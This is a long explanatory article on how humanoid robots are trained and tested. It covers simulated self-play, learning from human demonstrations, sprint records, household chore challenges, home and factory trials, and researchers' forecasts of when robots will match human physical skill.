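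Figure gives detailed training numbers only for System 0, a network with 10 million weights. The engineers converted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement to fit the robot's joints. They then trained the network to follow these movements without falling over, in more than 200,000 copies of a simulation with randomised physics. Because they scored the network on how well it followed human movement, they didn't have to write separate scores for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. If each copy ran at normal speed, an hour of training would provide 23 years of experience.

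According to Figure, this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company's announcement includes no test of the network against the old code, so the line count doesn't show how much better the robot became.

In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. It shut a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. If each action worked 99 per cent of the time and the robot could not recover from mistakes, it would complete only 54 per cent of its attempts. Figure says the robot recovers from some errors, which should raise that rate.

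Other demonstrations included picking a pill out of an organiser and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. Figure says these tasks were not possible before it added touch sensors to the fingertips and cameras to the palms. Its use of touch sensors partly supports Brooks, who had criticised the company for planning to teach robots handwork mainly from video.

### Learning football by self-play

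A score can also come from an opponent. In 2024 *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* had already reported training a miniature humanoid to play one-against-one football, including getting up quickly after a fall. Skild AI, an American company that develops control models for many kinds of robot, applied the idea in 2026 to S1, its main model. (Despite the name, S1 has nothing to do with Figure's System 1.)

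Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how a model played against recent versions of itself in simulation, so its opponents improved as it did. Its only objective was to score goals, but it learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for these skills. The company transferred the policy to a real humanoid after 140 years of simulated play. Competition between gazelles and cheetahs keeps up selection pressure in the same way, though the opponents here belong to one "species" and share everything they learn.

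Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) explains that the model first practised drills for kicking and dribbling, each with its own reward and a human movement to copy. Only then did it train on goals alone, so the experiment does not show that a robot can discover football from the score alone.

Gathering 140 years of experience takes far less than 140 years when many simulated matches run at once. Humanoids Daily notes that the company did not disclose how long the training took or how many matches ran in parallel. If it used as many copies as Figure did, all running at normal speed, the training would take about six hours. The model had about 1.2 million hours of play, roughly 40 times the 29,000 hours a person would get by practising four hours a day for 20 years. Robots still learn from experience much less efficiently than people do, but engineers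 can give them more of it where a simulator is good enough.

### Learning from people

For most handwork there is no simulator that good, so robots learn largely from people. The most direct method trains a network on recordings of teleoperation to produce the operator's commands from the robot's sensor readings. With this method, mistakes can build up. If the robot reaches a centimetre too far to the left, it may end up in a position that no operator recorded, where its next command is likely to be worse.

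In *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026), the company's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, compares four sources of training data. Teleoperation produces very high-quality recordings, but slowly and with little variety. Gloves that record a person's movements are slightly quicker to use, but their data is slightly less directly applicable to a robot. Human video is abundant and varied but hard to translate to robots, and simulation is plentiful but differs from the real world. Pathak's approach is to combine all four.

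Video is hard for robots to learn from, partly because it doesn't record forces or touch, as Brooks stressed, and partly because human and robot bodies differ. El Español's *Robots que aprenden a hacer tareas viendo vídeos de humanos* (2026) describes Skild's view that translating a human hand's movements into those of an industrial arm is an enormous problem. Navigation avoids much of this problem, because a robot can follow a person's path through a room without having the person's hands. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone.

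Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* argues that robots need trillions of examples, and that real-world recordings cannot supply that many in the near future. Whether they can depends on what counts as an example. If each command counts and a robot receives 50 a second, one robot would need 634 years to record a trillion examples. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need a little under two years, which would be expensive but possible. Lack of variety is a bigger worry, since a thousand robots in a few laboratories would mostly record the same rooms and objects.

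Pre-training on varied data has already reduced the number of new examples a robot needs. After watching one video of a task it had not met before, S1 succeeded 66 per cent of the time, according to TecnoAndroid's *Skild AI, il robot impara un compito guardando un solo video*. The usual approach, further training on demonstrations of the particular task, needed about 380 demonstrations to match that. For the longest tasks, that meant 50 to 100 hours of teleoperation. With 2,000 demonstrations, however, the usual approach reached 86 per cent, so learning from a single video is faster but less reliable. Even at 86 per cent, a robot would fail about one time in seven. Pathak told Wessling that the model was not quite ready for people's homes.

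### Why a towel is harder to simulate than a runner

If a simulator could reproduce household objects well, robots could practise with towels and dough for centuries of simulated time, as S1 practised football. Friction and the number of possible contacts make even rigid objects hard to simulate, and softness adds further problems.

The position of a running robot with 30 joints can be described by 36 numbers: one angle for each joint, three for the trunk's location and three for its tilt. A towel can bend anywhere, so even a coarse model of it, a grid of 100 by 100 points, needs 30,000 numbers. The towel can also touch itself, and any of about 50 million pairs of points might come into contact. Halving the distance between points gives four times as many of them, and in the simplest simulation methods the time steps must also be half as long, so the computation increases eightfold. For a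 solid object such as a sponge, it increases sixteenfold.

The model also needs the right values for stiffness, weight and friction. Engineers can weigh a robot's legs once and use the result for every run, but towels differ from each other, and the same towel behaves differently when wet. Errors also last longer in folding than in running. A running robot that lands slightly badly can correct itself on the next step, but a misplaced fold stays there and affects everything the robot does afterwards.

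The silicone robot showed that simulating soft materials can work. But Matthews and colleagues chose the material, used only one body, and dusted the floor with cornstarch to suit the simulator. A household robot can't change a kitchen floor in this way. Niu and colleagues simulated walking but recorded handwork, which makes sense when simulations of walking are much more reliable than simulations of handwork.

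### Does progress follow automation?

Robots may catch up fastest where optimisation is automatic, as in control, and slowest where people still optimise by trial and error, as with hands, skin and actuators. This hypothesis would explain much of this unevenness. If it is correct, premise 3 is wrong about control but roughly right about bodies.

Robots overtook people at running after engineers replaced hand-written controllers with learned ones. Automated methods have helped less with the design of robot hands. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) finds that most co-design research concerns mobility, and that systematic work on manipulation is "still nascent".

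But human designers, not an automatic search, came up with the wide, flat motors that made agile legged robots possible and the pendulum model behind the record-breaking BP2. Design by people can evidently move fast. Automatic body design has moved slowly. It is more than 30 years old, yet in 2023 Matthews and colleagues wrote that human designers had determined almost every detail of every robot built until then.

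Handwork is even harder for the hypothesis to explain, because its control policies also come from automatic training. In Niu's experiments the hardware was adequate and the trained policy fell short, so the weaker part was the one that engineers optimise automatically. A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that only the training was automatic, since a person had to demonstrate every example. But this reply brings the hypothesis close to the earlier explanation from data and feedback. The hypothesis would then depend on whether the whole cycle of trying something, scoring it and trying again can run without people.

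This revised version is better because it accounts for the satellite antenna, which could be tested easily and accurately, and explains why robots can learn precise work before easy housework. According to NVIDIA, Skild's model controls two-armed robots that install parts in computer systems and fasten 16 screws. Screws and metal bars are rigid and nearly identical from one machine to the next.

Researchers are also starting to apply automatic design to robot hands. *Co-design is powerful and not free* describes a project that optimised the stiffness of soft grippers together with the way they grasped. The resulting grippers clearly beat manually designed ones, both in simulation and in physical tests. *House of Dextra* (2025) applies co-design to dexterous hands. These projects offer a direct test of the hypothesis. If it is right, hands designed this way should soon improve much faster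 than robot hands have so far.

Even then, some qualities, such as durability, would still take a long time to measure. A hand that grasps ten objects a minute would have to run non-stop for 83 days to make the 1.2 million grasps of one working year. Running it at one grasp a second shortens the test to two weeks but may wear the tendons differently. A simulator could replace the test only if researchers already knew how the artificial skin tears and the tendons fray, and for a new material they would have to learn that by wearing out real samples.

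## Robots tested in races, household tasks and work

In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Three weeks later, Figure reported that its humanoids had failed nearly half their attempts to make beds, fold towels and pick up toys in unfamiliar homes. Much of the contrast arises because robots are better at moving around than at handling objects, but some of it comes from how people test them. A race records a machine's best run, and a promotional video shows an attempt that worked. A trial that counts every attempt gives a success rate. Only daily use shows how often a robot breaks down, how much help it needs and what its work costs.

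### Races against human records

The running records come from two events in Beijing. On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a humanoid built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, won a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that it steered itself. In August, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in a speed-skating hall. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Tiangong robots also beat the human records for 400 and 1,500 metres.

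| Race | Robot | Men's record | Robot's average speed (km/h) | Robot's lead in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 41.7 | 11% |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 37.7 | 13% |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s | 38.1 | 45% |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 25.1 | 14% |

A year earlier, the winner of the 100 metres at the first Games took 21.50 seconds, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros* (2026). Global Times puts the previous best at just over 12 seconds, but Understanding AI (2026) also puts it above 20 seconds.

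The robots' lead is largest over 1,500 metres, mainly because people tire. The average speed of the human record is 22 per cent lower over 1,500 metres than over 400 metres, while Tiangong's was slightly higher over the longer race, where the standing start matters less. The lead over a half-marathon is smaller, but a different robot ran that race four months earlier, and it had to keep its motors cool and its battery going for 50 minutes.

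The fastest animals still run much faster than robots. In 2012 a zoo cheetah called Sarah ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds. Tiangong would still have had more than 30 metres to go when she finished. Ostriches, which also run on two legs, reach about 70 kilometres an hour. Bolt, a 75-kilogram humanoid from the company MirrorMe, can reach about 40 kilometres an hour.

### The conditions behind the records

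The roboticist Jonathan Roberts says that a robot needs a torso, two arms, two legs and its own power source, with no trailing cables, to enter the Games. Those rules leave designers a lot of freedom. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* describes Tiangong Ultra as a specialist track model whose makers gave it better joints, a lighter structure and a streamlined shape for 2026. Designers can also lengthen a robot's legs for one event, which a human sprinter cannot do.

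Few designs were this fast. According to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026), all four finalists over 400 metres beat the human record, but three were Lightning robots entered by different teams, so the final included only two models.

Stopping was a problem too. After its 8.86-second semi-final, Tiangong ran into a thick crash mat beyond the finish and fell over, and a small fire broke out in its torso. Hitting the mat at its average speed for that race would be like falling more than 6 metres. In the other semi-final, a robot came apart while running. Crashing after the finish doesn't invalidate a sprint time, but nobody would want a robot that can stop only by crashing in a warehouse.

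The jumping result is harder to interpret. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra cleared 2.8843 metres in a standing high jump demonstration, and counts this as beating the human record. The men's high jump record is 2.45 metres, but high jumpers take a run-up, take off from one foot and have to clear a bar. The standing high jump was last an Olympic event in 1912 and has no official record today. Jumping without a run-up is harder, which makes the robot's jump more impressive. However, a figure given to a tenth of a millimetre looks more like the height some part of the robot reached than the height of a bar. If so, a volleyball player 1.9 metres tall who jumps one metre does about as well, because the top of their head reaches 2.9 metres.

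Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that none of these results replaces an official human record, because the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions. The running times are still good evidence about peak performance on a prepared track, and on that narrow measure the prediction that robots will long lag behind people has already failed.

### Table tennis

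Unlike a sprinter, a table tennis player has to respond to an opponent, often within half a second. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a robot arm, mounted on rails so it could move sideways and forwards, against 29 people it had not played before. It won 13 of the matches, beating every beginner and 55 per cent of the intermediate players but losing to all the advanced ones. The robot could not serve, and the rules allowed for this.

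That result is more than two years old, so it sets only a minimum for what robots can do now. The Beijing Games added table tennis in 2026, but matches between robots don't show how well either robot would play against a skilled person.

The 2024 table tennis result suggests that speed is not the main obstacle in manual tasks. Table tennis is fast, and hitting a ball counts as manipulation, but every ball is nearly identical and touches the bat for only about a thousandth of a second. After that, its path depends on its speed, its spin and the air. A robot can fold a towel at any pace, but it stays in contact with the cloth throughout, and the cloth keeps changing shape.

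### Holson's first list

In September 2025, after that year's robot games had disappointed him, Benjie Holson published the list of fifteen chores that Brooks cited. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* groups the chores into five events (doors, laundry, simple tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The laundry tasks, from bronze to gold, are folding an inside-out T-shirt, turning a sock inside out, and hanging up a man's dress shirt after fixing an inside-out sleeve and fastening a button.

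The rules required an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working without human control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He chose the tasks to expose the weaknesses of learning from demonstrations, and estimated that the dress shirt task was three to ten years away. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025 with a robot that got through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds.

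Physical Intelligence had completed most of the other tasks by December. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11 completed tasks and Understanding AI counts 10, perhaps because the robot broke the rules by peeling the orange with a tool. One robot won a gold medal for going through a self-closing door while holding it open. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more.

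Each task needed its own training. For the sock, people guided the robot through 176 successful examples, which made up about eight hours of data. Even then, the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks and succeeded only 52 per cent of the time on average.

A medal requires only one success. If each attempt has a 52 per cent chance of succeeding, a team that films three attempts has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one good video. An owner who asked the robot for five such chores in a row would see all five done only 4 per cent of the time. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing its success rate, because the videos would have been easy to misread without it.

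Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would need force sensors, which the robots lacked. He told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist can show forces indirectly, because the rubber on the gripper bends and a knife dents the bread it presses on. But he warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. In his experience, each step towards more general skill takes about ten times as much data.

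Another company has since reported better results on three of the tasks. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, a robot from the Chinese firm Star Motion Era peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds with a tool. The Star Motion Era robot also turned a sock inside out after 120 training examples, compared with 176 for Physical Intelligence's. The reported times are for successful runs, so they show that the tasks can be done at that speed but not how often the robot succeeds.

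### The harder list

Holson published fifteen more tasks in January 2026. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* asks robots to catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail, make a bed, open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and take out the rubbish. The gold tasks include sorting a hand of cards and putting on a duvet cover. The tenfold time allowance gives a robot 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

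Extra time doesn't help with some of the new tasks. A robot has about half a second to catch an egg tossed gently from a metre away, and a hammer swung slowly doesn't drive a nail. Nearly all the tasks on the first list allowed a robot to pause, look again and retry.

By early September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Figure tested bed-making later that month, but to a looser standard than Holson's, which requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. The lack of announced solutions is weak evidence that current robots can't do the tasks, since companies may prefer to work on something they can sell. But companies quickly attempted the first list, and a medal for the second would have been good publicity.

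Holson called cooking an egg and taking out the rubbish "long horizon" tasks, but neither took him more than five minutes. People also do physical jobs that last for hours, such as rebuilding an engine or assembling kitchen cabinets. For such jobs, a robot has to remember what it has already done. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model has a memory of at most 15 minutes, which it achieves by compressing what it saw into text.

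### Benchmarks with the same conditions for everyone

Companies' success rates are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tasks, objects and rooms. A simulated benchmark can give every policy the same test. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 30 tasks for simulated Shadow hands, which each have 123 touch sensors.

The tasks come in six families of five. In each family, a policy learns four tasks from 50 demonstrations each and a fifth from only eight. For example, it may practise pressing the buttons on a lamp and a phone, then have to switch on a monitor. A policy that has learned how to press buttons should need few demonstrations with the monitor, while one that has memorised movements will do badly. Cheng and colleagues ran each task 100 times, changing the camera, the lighting, the physics or the positions of objects in most trials.

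The best policy overall was π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence. It succeeded 24.4 per cent of the time. Its results varied greatly by family:

| Type of task | Success with 50 demonstrations | Success with 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | 40.5% | 20% |
| Turning knobs and handles | 59.8% | 46% |
| Opening something and moving an object | 28.0% | 3% |
| Arranging several items in order | 1.0% | 0% |
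| Fitting two parts together | 3.0% | 1% |
| Moving jointed objects with both hands | 32.5% | 4% |

None of the six policies averaged more than 15 per cent on the tasks with eight demonstrations. Training π0.5 on the four related tasks raised its success rate on the fifth by an average of only 4.2 percentage points, so little of what it learned carried over.

People recorded all 1,248 successful demonstrations by controlling the same simulated hands, so the simulator and the hands were good enough for the tasks. The weakness was therefore in the policies or in how little data they had.

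In another simulated test, a humanoid robot was much better at walking than at handling objects. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had nine leading language models direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. Whenever a robot moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers round it.

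Language models are not the usual way to control fingers, so this understates what a specialised policy could do. The software between the model and the machine also causes some of the trouble. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When the researchers let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes. This large improvement required neither a better model nor a better hand, though 4 minutes is still slow for the task.

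### Unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published the largest recent test of robots doing manual work in real homes. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco, where robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. A version trained without Figure's large dataset of human activity succeeded in 9 per cent, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

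Figure marked the trials strictly. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the test, reports that a robot passed the tidying task only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys in a room. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. If the success rate for tidying matched the average and the robot had one independent chance with each of 14 toys, it must have handled each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

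Figure describes the result as "zero-shot", meaning that the robots had no training in those homes or with those toys, towels and bedding. They had trained on the same three chores elsewhere, so the test measured generalisation to new places and objects but provided little evidence about new tasks. Figure also chose the chores. Still, 420 counted trials in 30 homes are far better evidence than a video, and the 56 per cent result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 52 to 61 per cent. It should be somewhat wider because trials in the same home share a layout.

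The robots were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that folding four towels took more than five minutes in one video. Figure 03, the humanoid in the test, walks at up to 1.2 metres a second (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). Tiangong averaged nearly ten times that speed in the 100-metre final. The robot that outran Bolt and the one that folds towels are different machines, whereas a person can both sprint and fold towels.

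Whole-body movement in unfamiliar rooms seems to be easier. Apple researchers trained a system called HALO in 1,000 simulated homes and tested it on a Unitree G1 in unfamiliar real interiors. Robots following spoken or written requests usually end up handling objects, but HALO's tasks mostly involved moving: sitting on a chair, squeezing sideways through a half-open door, crawling under a table or pushing a box. It succeeded in 91 per cent of 360 trials, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). The two tests used different robots and different standards, so the gap between 91 and 56 per cent is only a rough guide, but the simulated warehouse and dishwasher results also suggest that movement is easier.

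In November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes a rival to Figure's humanoid, said that existing robots could not pick up an apple if somebody moved the table. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied with a 41-second video in which a person moves the table and the robot still finds the apple, as Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* (2026) reports. One success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, but it doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

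Robots succeed much more often when a company trains them for a chosen task. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced a model called GEN-1. The company says it succeeds 99 per cent of the time on tasks where earlier models succeeded 64 per cent of the time, and works about three times as fast as the previous best. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* quotes the company as saying that each result took only an hour of robot data. If that holds up outside the company's own tests, training a robot for a new job will become much cheaper, even if each job still needs its own training.

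### Robots at work

Whether 99 per cent is good enough depends on how often the robot repeats the task. BMW's trial of an earlier Figure robot, Figure 02, gives a realistic pace. Over ten months in 2025, the robot picked up sheet-metal parts at a factory in South Carolina and positioned them for welding, moving more than 90,000 in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. At that pace, a robot with a 99 per cent success rate would make a mistake every 83 minutes on average. To average one mistake in an eight-hour shift, it would need to succeed 99.83 per cent of the time. At the same pace and one shift a day, the buyers Moravec described, who would tolerate a failure after six months, would accept about one mistake in 72,000 parts.

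A dropped part matters less if the robot can pick it up again, so the time between calls for human help is a better measure than the raw error rate. Hardware faults are more serious because someone has to repair them. The BMW trial exposed weaknesses in the forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for its next model, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*. BMW also had to adapt the factory to the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage.

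Robots deployed for pharmacy work can have narrow skills. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a warehouse shelf, one at a time, and put them in a chute for delivery workers. It took about 40 seconds per box, or 90 boxes an hour. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. But whenever the warehouse stocked a new product, the company had to train the robot to pick it up, whereas a new employee can usually pick up an unfamiliar box without training.

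A more favourable case comes from a French laundry, where Gobano Robotics says its two-armed machine folded towels for 18 hours with a 99.5 per cent success rate, at 68 per cent of a person's pace. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that the machine puts awkward towels back on the unfolded pile to try again later, so nobody has to help. In 18 hours it folds as many towels as a person would in about 12, which is longer than a normal shift. A robot can therefore be useful even if it is slower than a person, provided it keeps going. This one has a fixed base and only folds towels.

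Specialised machines like these have succeeded for decades. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, most of them far simpler than a humanoid. Understanding AI argues that conventional automation has already taken over most of the single tasks that justify a large effort. The remaining jobs change too often, or combine too many small tasks, to be worth automating one at a time, so generalisation matters a great deal commercially.

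The robots on sale for homes are expensive for what they do. Isaac, a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics, can take most of an hour to fold a large basket. Its subscription alone costs $450 a month, or $15 a basket for a household that does one every day. 1X advertises its humanoid NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and plans to deliver it with only basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise chores it has not learned.

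A robot can be useful before it is reliable if people help it remotely, but then a finished chore does not show what the robot can do alone. The number of robots one person can supervise would be a better measure. If each robot needs help for one minute in every twenty, one person could supervise at most twenty, and fewer in practice because some robots would get stuck at the same time.

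## Forecasts of when robots will match human physical ability

In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker several years before they could outrun the fastest people, but robots reached the running milestone first. Current forecasts of when robots will match human manual skill range from about two years to many decades, and the older forecasts show that such dates are unreliable.

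### What AI researchers predicted

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 30 of them answered each question on a physical task, such as when a two-legged robot would "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", when a machine would "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", or when general-purpose robot hardware would be able to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions.

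Grace's team put the same questions to 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which added the harder task of wiring a new house given only what a human electrician would be told. In every round, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

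The table gives the year by which researchers thought each task was as likely as not to be feasible.

| Task | 2016, pooled | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | 2023, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 |
| Laundry | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | By 2033 |
| Any LEGO set | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 |
| House wiring | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 |

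Grace's team calculated the pooled dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Scott Alexander calculated the median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* by taking the middle response. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and averaging take judgement, so a difference of two years between the columns means little.

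### How the predictions have fared

Robots have effectively met the running milestone. Honor's Lightning robot would cover 5 kilometres in 11 minutes 57 seconds at its average pace in the April 2026 Beijing half-marathon. Joshua Cheptegei took 12 minutes 35 seconds when he set the 5,000-metre world record on the track in 2020.

The race was four times as long as the one in the question, which made it harder, but barriers lined the course. Scientific American (2026) reports that Lightning hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to set it upright. The robots shared the event with thousands of human athletes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), but Lightning beat the best human runners on time, not head to head. Still, the question was only about what a laboratory could do within a year, and a 5-kilometre win is surely within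 reach. The median answer from 2016 was right to the year, and the one from 2022 was six years too late.

Progress on folding laundry, by contrast, has been slower than forecast. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 90 per cent chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Gobano's machine and Figure's humanoid fold towels more slowly than a person does, and the standard also covers shirts and trousers. The definition would be satisfied if a laboratory could meet that standard within a year of trying. This might be possible, but several companies have already been trying hard.

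In 2019 another team asked a small group when robots would match humans at laundry. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the median of 16 answers as a 55 per cent chance within ten years and 92 per cent within twenty. The ten-year date is 2029, so this more cautious forecast could still prove accurate.

The evidence on LEGO is indirect. In simulated tests by Cheng and colleagues, even the best policy rarely fitted two parts together, which is far short of being able to build any LEGO set on sale. House wiring looks harder still, since an electrician must thread cable through walls, work on ladders and make hundreds of reliable connections.

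### How far to trust the surveys

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for laundry became five and a half years later and the date for the race six years later, so in both years researchers put laundry about five years away and the race ten. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If he is right, the 2016 forecast for the race owed much of its accuracy to luck.

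Rethink Priorities judged in February 2023 that the experts had done fairly well across all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The experts' Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

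The 2023 respondents also misjudged which tasks would come first. They expected AI to be able to wire a house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. Three years after the survey, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Alpöge guided the work, so the proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's condition of no further human input. Even so, AI has progressed much further in mathematics than in wiring, as Erdil's ranking implies.

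Respondents may not have had physical work in mind. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. These two milestones should be nearly the same. One explanation that Grace and colleagues consider is that people think of manual work when the question mentions occupations and forget it when the question mentions tasks. If so, the 2047 date is weak evidence of when robots will match human physical ability.

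### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, which he grades every New Year. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped to see them by 2040. He also predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would show a robot that could get around almost any American home. Neither prediction has failed. Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, but not until 2026.

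Brooks has since become more pessimistic, or at least more blunt. In his September 2025 essay, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, "any time within decades". Because the forecast covers both skill and price, a dexterous robot that cost more than a worker would not refute it. It would be wrong if, in the 2030s, a humanoid did all of Holson's chores in strangers' homes as fast as a person and for less than a person's wage.

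Brooks's forecast rests partly on his argument about touch and partly on his experience of turning research into products. A Deccan Herald profile recounts his advice to Aaron Edsinger, a graduate student who wanted to start a robot company. Brooks told him to picture the work of shipping a robot as a sheet of graph paper, where his dissertation had coloured in one square and the rest were deployment, reliability and manufacturing.

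Self-driving cars are his best precedent. Ernst Dickmanns's car began driving itself in Europe in 1987, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until about 2020, about 33 years later. That gap may exaggerate the usual delay, because the 1987 car was nowhere near ready for city traffic. Counting from a later, more capable demonstration would give a shorter gap, and it isn't clear which stage of development today's household robots have reached.

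Brooks has a commercial interest too. His company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that investors have asked why it bothers making them when, in their view, humanoids will soon take most jobs. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told the Herald that robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. That is a fair objection to Brooks's view of the business, but not to his forecast of when robots will become dexterous.

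### Those who expect many years

Understanding AI concluded in September 2026, after interviews with many roboticists, that overcoming the remaining problems would take "many years — maybe even decades". The estimate is the reporter's own summary, not a poll, and is based on six separate obstacles: handling objects, generalisation, jobs that last for hours, reliability, cost and safety.

A long list of obstacles need not mean a long wait, because different teams can work on them at the same time. The date then depends on whichever obstacle takes longest to solve. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, says manipulation is the unsolved problem that holds back more than 90 per cent of the value. He isn't worried about long jobs, because he expects general AI companies to solve the planning while robotics companies supply skills lasting five to ten minutes. The reporter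 doubts that planning and physical skills can be separated so neatly, since people often change their plans because of something they notice while working.

This middle view would be too pessimistic if, by 2028 or so, one model could learn a new chore from a few examples and then work a full shift without help in a building it had never seen.

### Company timelines

The shortest forecasts come from people who sell or finance humanoids. Brooks reported in 2025 that many of them expected robots to take over human manual work as early as 2027, and that the more cautious expected a significant economic effect by 2030. The 2027 forecast already looks wrong, given that Figure's robots failed 44 per cent of their household trials in September 2026.

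Elon Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. According to Deccan Herald, he has also said that it could reach five times a person's yearly productivity because it can work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes up about 1,800 of them, so the ratio is close to five. But the claim assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and never stops for charging or repairs. If it worked at 68 per cent of human pace, as the towel machine did, the figure would fall to 3.3 even with no stops.

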